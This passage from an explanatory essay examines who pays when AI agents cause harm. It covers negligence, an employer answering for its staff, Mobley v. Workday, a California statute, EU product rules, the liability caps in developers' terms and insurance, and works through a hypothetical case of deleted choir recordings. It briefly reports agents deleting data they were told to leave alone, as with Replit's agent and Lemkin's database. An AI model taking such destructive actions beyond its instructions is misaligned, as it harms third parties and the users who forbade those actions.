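Rivers held Air Canada liable for its own carelessness, but an employer can have to pay for its staff's wrongdoing even if it was careful. Courts would have to extend that rule to software by analogy, as Lior proposes. The extension makes most sense for a business that replaces staff with software. If a shop has to pay when its clerk gives a customer's address to a stranger, it would be odd if it could avoid paying by giving the clerk's job to an agent.

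*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, extends responsibility from the deployer to the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only supplied tools and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

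In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead. US employment discrimination laws apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer, and she accepted that Workday could be an agent because employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. "Agent" here means the company, not its software. Lin contrasted Workday's role with that of a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to filter candidates by criteria the employer has chosen. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

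The distinction is also useful outside hiring. The more a product decides for itself, the weaker its maker's argument that customers alone are responsible for the result.

### "The AI did it"

Heckman and Wobbrock warned in 1999 that blaming an agent wouldn't work as a defence. Under a California statute that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to a 2026 summary of US law by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

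Defendants may still argue that their AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. A maker can't argue that the agent acted independently, but it can argue that no reasonable test would have revealed a problem. The two arguments may sound alike in court, since makers often fail to foresee what an agent will do because it acts independently. But the maker now has to explain what it did to find out how the agent would behave.

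The law covers people who use AI as well as companies that make it. If Daniel sued Rosa in California, she couldn't defend herself by saying that the agent deleted the recordings on its own. She could still argue that she had no reason to expect the deletion and that the maker was mostly at fault. The law doesn't set each party's share of the damages.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

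Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states had until that date to write it into their own laws. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts can consider a product's ability to learn after its release, and a maker remains responsible for defects that arise from its own updates. This weakens the excuse Matthias made for the manufacturer in his learning elevator example.

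The directive also treats lost data as damage, so Daniel could claim the cost of replacing his recordings, unless he had a copy he could restore for free. The directive covers only data that people don't use professionally, so he couldn't claim under it if he used the recordings for work, for example to advertise himself as a wedding pianist. Lemkin's business database would be excluded for the same reason. In those cases, the victims would have to rely on contracts or prove negligence.

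The directive makes it easier to prove a defect. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption.

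Daniel would still have to argue his case. The maker could argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent never to make a mistake, and that one loss in 5,000 jobs is a good record. A court might reply that people do expect a tidying program to leave strangers' files alone, especially if a simple rule would have protected those files.

The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person harmed by a careless deployer therefore still depends on national law, which varies by country. The proposal would have done little for Daniel, since a program that tidies folders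 wouldn't have counted as high-risk.

The product rules are unlikely to help people harmed by free agents such as OpenClaw, because the directive doesn't cover open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects volunteers, but it means that the person who installs such an agent may be the only one a victim can sue.

### What the terms leave to the user

Developers' terms of use assign a good deal of responsibility to users. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for the actions its services took in response to their requests. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms, users were to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before relying on it.

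The limits on compensation matter more. For customers outside Europe, OpenAI's terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's terms set the same cap but counted only six months of payments. A customer paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, however much damage the agent had caused. Some courts refuse to enforce such limits, particularly when a company has been grossly careless, and European consumer law restricts them.

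A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so these caps don't apply to Daniel. He could claim his full €900 from the maker if he could prove his case. But he will probably sue Rosa instead, because he knows her name. If he wins €900 and she asks the maker to reimburse her, the maker can cite the cap. The terms therefore give makers some protection against strangers' losses too, as long as the stranger sues the user.

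A company can reasonably make users responsible for what they ask an agent to do, but making them responsible for everything it does is harder to defend, since that includes actions they forbade. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to leave his data alone, and a clause that broad would have made him responsible when the agent deleted it.

### Daniel's €900

Daniel could try several routes, and they lead to different people.

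| Route | Who would pay | What Daniel would have to show | What could stop him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Rosa | She was careless with other people's files | She had no warning, or has no money |
| Negligence | The maker | It knew or should have known of the weakness and did too little | The maker holds the evidence |
| Answering for another's acts | The choir, if it employs Rosa | She was careless while doing her job | She is an ordinary member |
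| New EU product rules | The maker | The agent was defective and destroyed his data | He used the recordings for work, or the agent came out too early |

Whichever route he chooses, the other side will ask why he kept his only copy in a folder the whole choir could edit. If a court decided he was one-third at fault, he would get €600. If Rosa and the maker were both liable, in many countries he could collect the full €600 from either and leave them to divide the cost.

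A lawyer would probably cost more than €600, so Daniel is unlikely to sue anyone. He may accept an apology and pay for the studio himself. The maker's 400 monthly victims might all do the same, and then it would have no financial reason to fix the problem. American class actions and European collective lawsuits, in which many people claim together, are meant for losses like these. But the victims must first find out that they share a complaint, and Daniel may not even know which agent deleted his files.

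### Who should bear the cost?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If users checked all 200,000 monthly jobs in shared folders at 50 cents each, the checks would cost €100,000. They would also work only if users read carefully, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do when approving commands. The maker's rule costs half as much, prevents nine losses in ten and doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

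The cost must also fall on someone whose behaviour it will change. If users pay, the maker gains little from spending €50,000 on the rule, because hardly any customer will notice the difference between one loss in 5,000 jobs and one in 50,000. If the maker pays, the rule cuts its total cost from €360,000 for 400 losses to €86,000, made up of €50,000 for the rule and €36,000 for the 40 remaining losses. Over two million jobs, that is about 4 cents a job.

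Users can prevent some harms more easily than makers can. Only Rosa knew that other members stored their recordings in the folder, and she could have said so immediately if the agent had asked whether everything in it was hers. A maker that had to pay for every loss might also build an agent that refuses to delete anything or asks about every file, because the maker would pay for mistaken deletions and earn nothing extra for a tidy folder. And if users never paid, some would stop taking obvious precautions. These are good reasons to make users pay for losses they could easily have prevented after a plain warning, but not for a failure rate they couldn't see.

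There is also a case for making those who benefit from an activity pay for the accidents it causes. Rosa got a tidy folder and the maker got her subscription fee, while Daniel got nothing and never agreed to the risk. It would be unfair to leave him with the loss merely because neither Rosa nor the maker was careless. This is the best argument for a rule like the EU's, which doesn't require carelessness. It is also an argument for making Rosa contribute, although €900 is a lot compared with the benefit she got from an afternoon's tidying.

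Makers can usually cover a €900 loss more easily than users can, and they can spread the cost over all their customers. But the same rule might bankrupt a small company after one bad update. The usual answer is insurance. Most countries require drivers to carry it, so that an injured pedestrian gets compensation even if the driver has no money. An insurer can also charge more to companies whose agents do more damage. American Express's promise to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network works in a similar way.

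Insurers have been cautious about AI, however. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses for 2026 that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Rosa's household insurance may not help either, since some policies cover damage to physical objects but not to data. Insurers price car insurance from decades of accident records, but a maker can change its agent overnight, so last year's figures are a poor guide. To set a fair price, an insurer would need the maker's test results and an up-to-date count of failures. Daniel needs the same information to prove his case, so a legal duty to keep and disclose it would help him whether the maker, the user or an insurer ends up paying.
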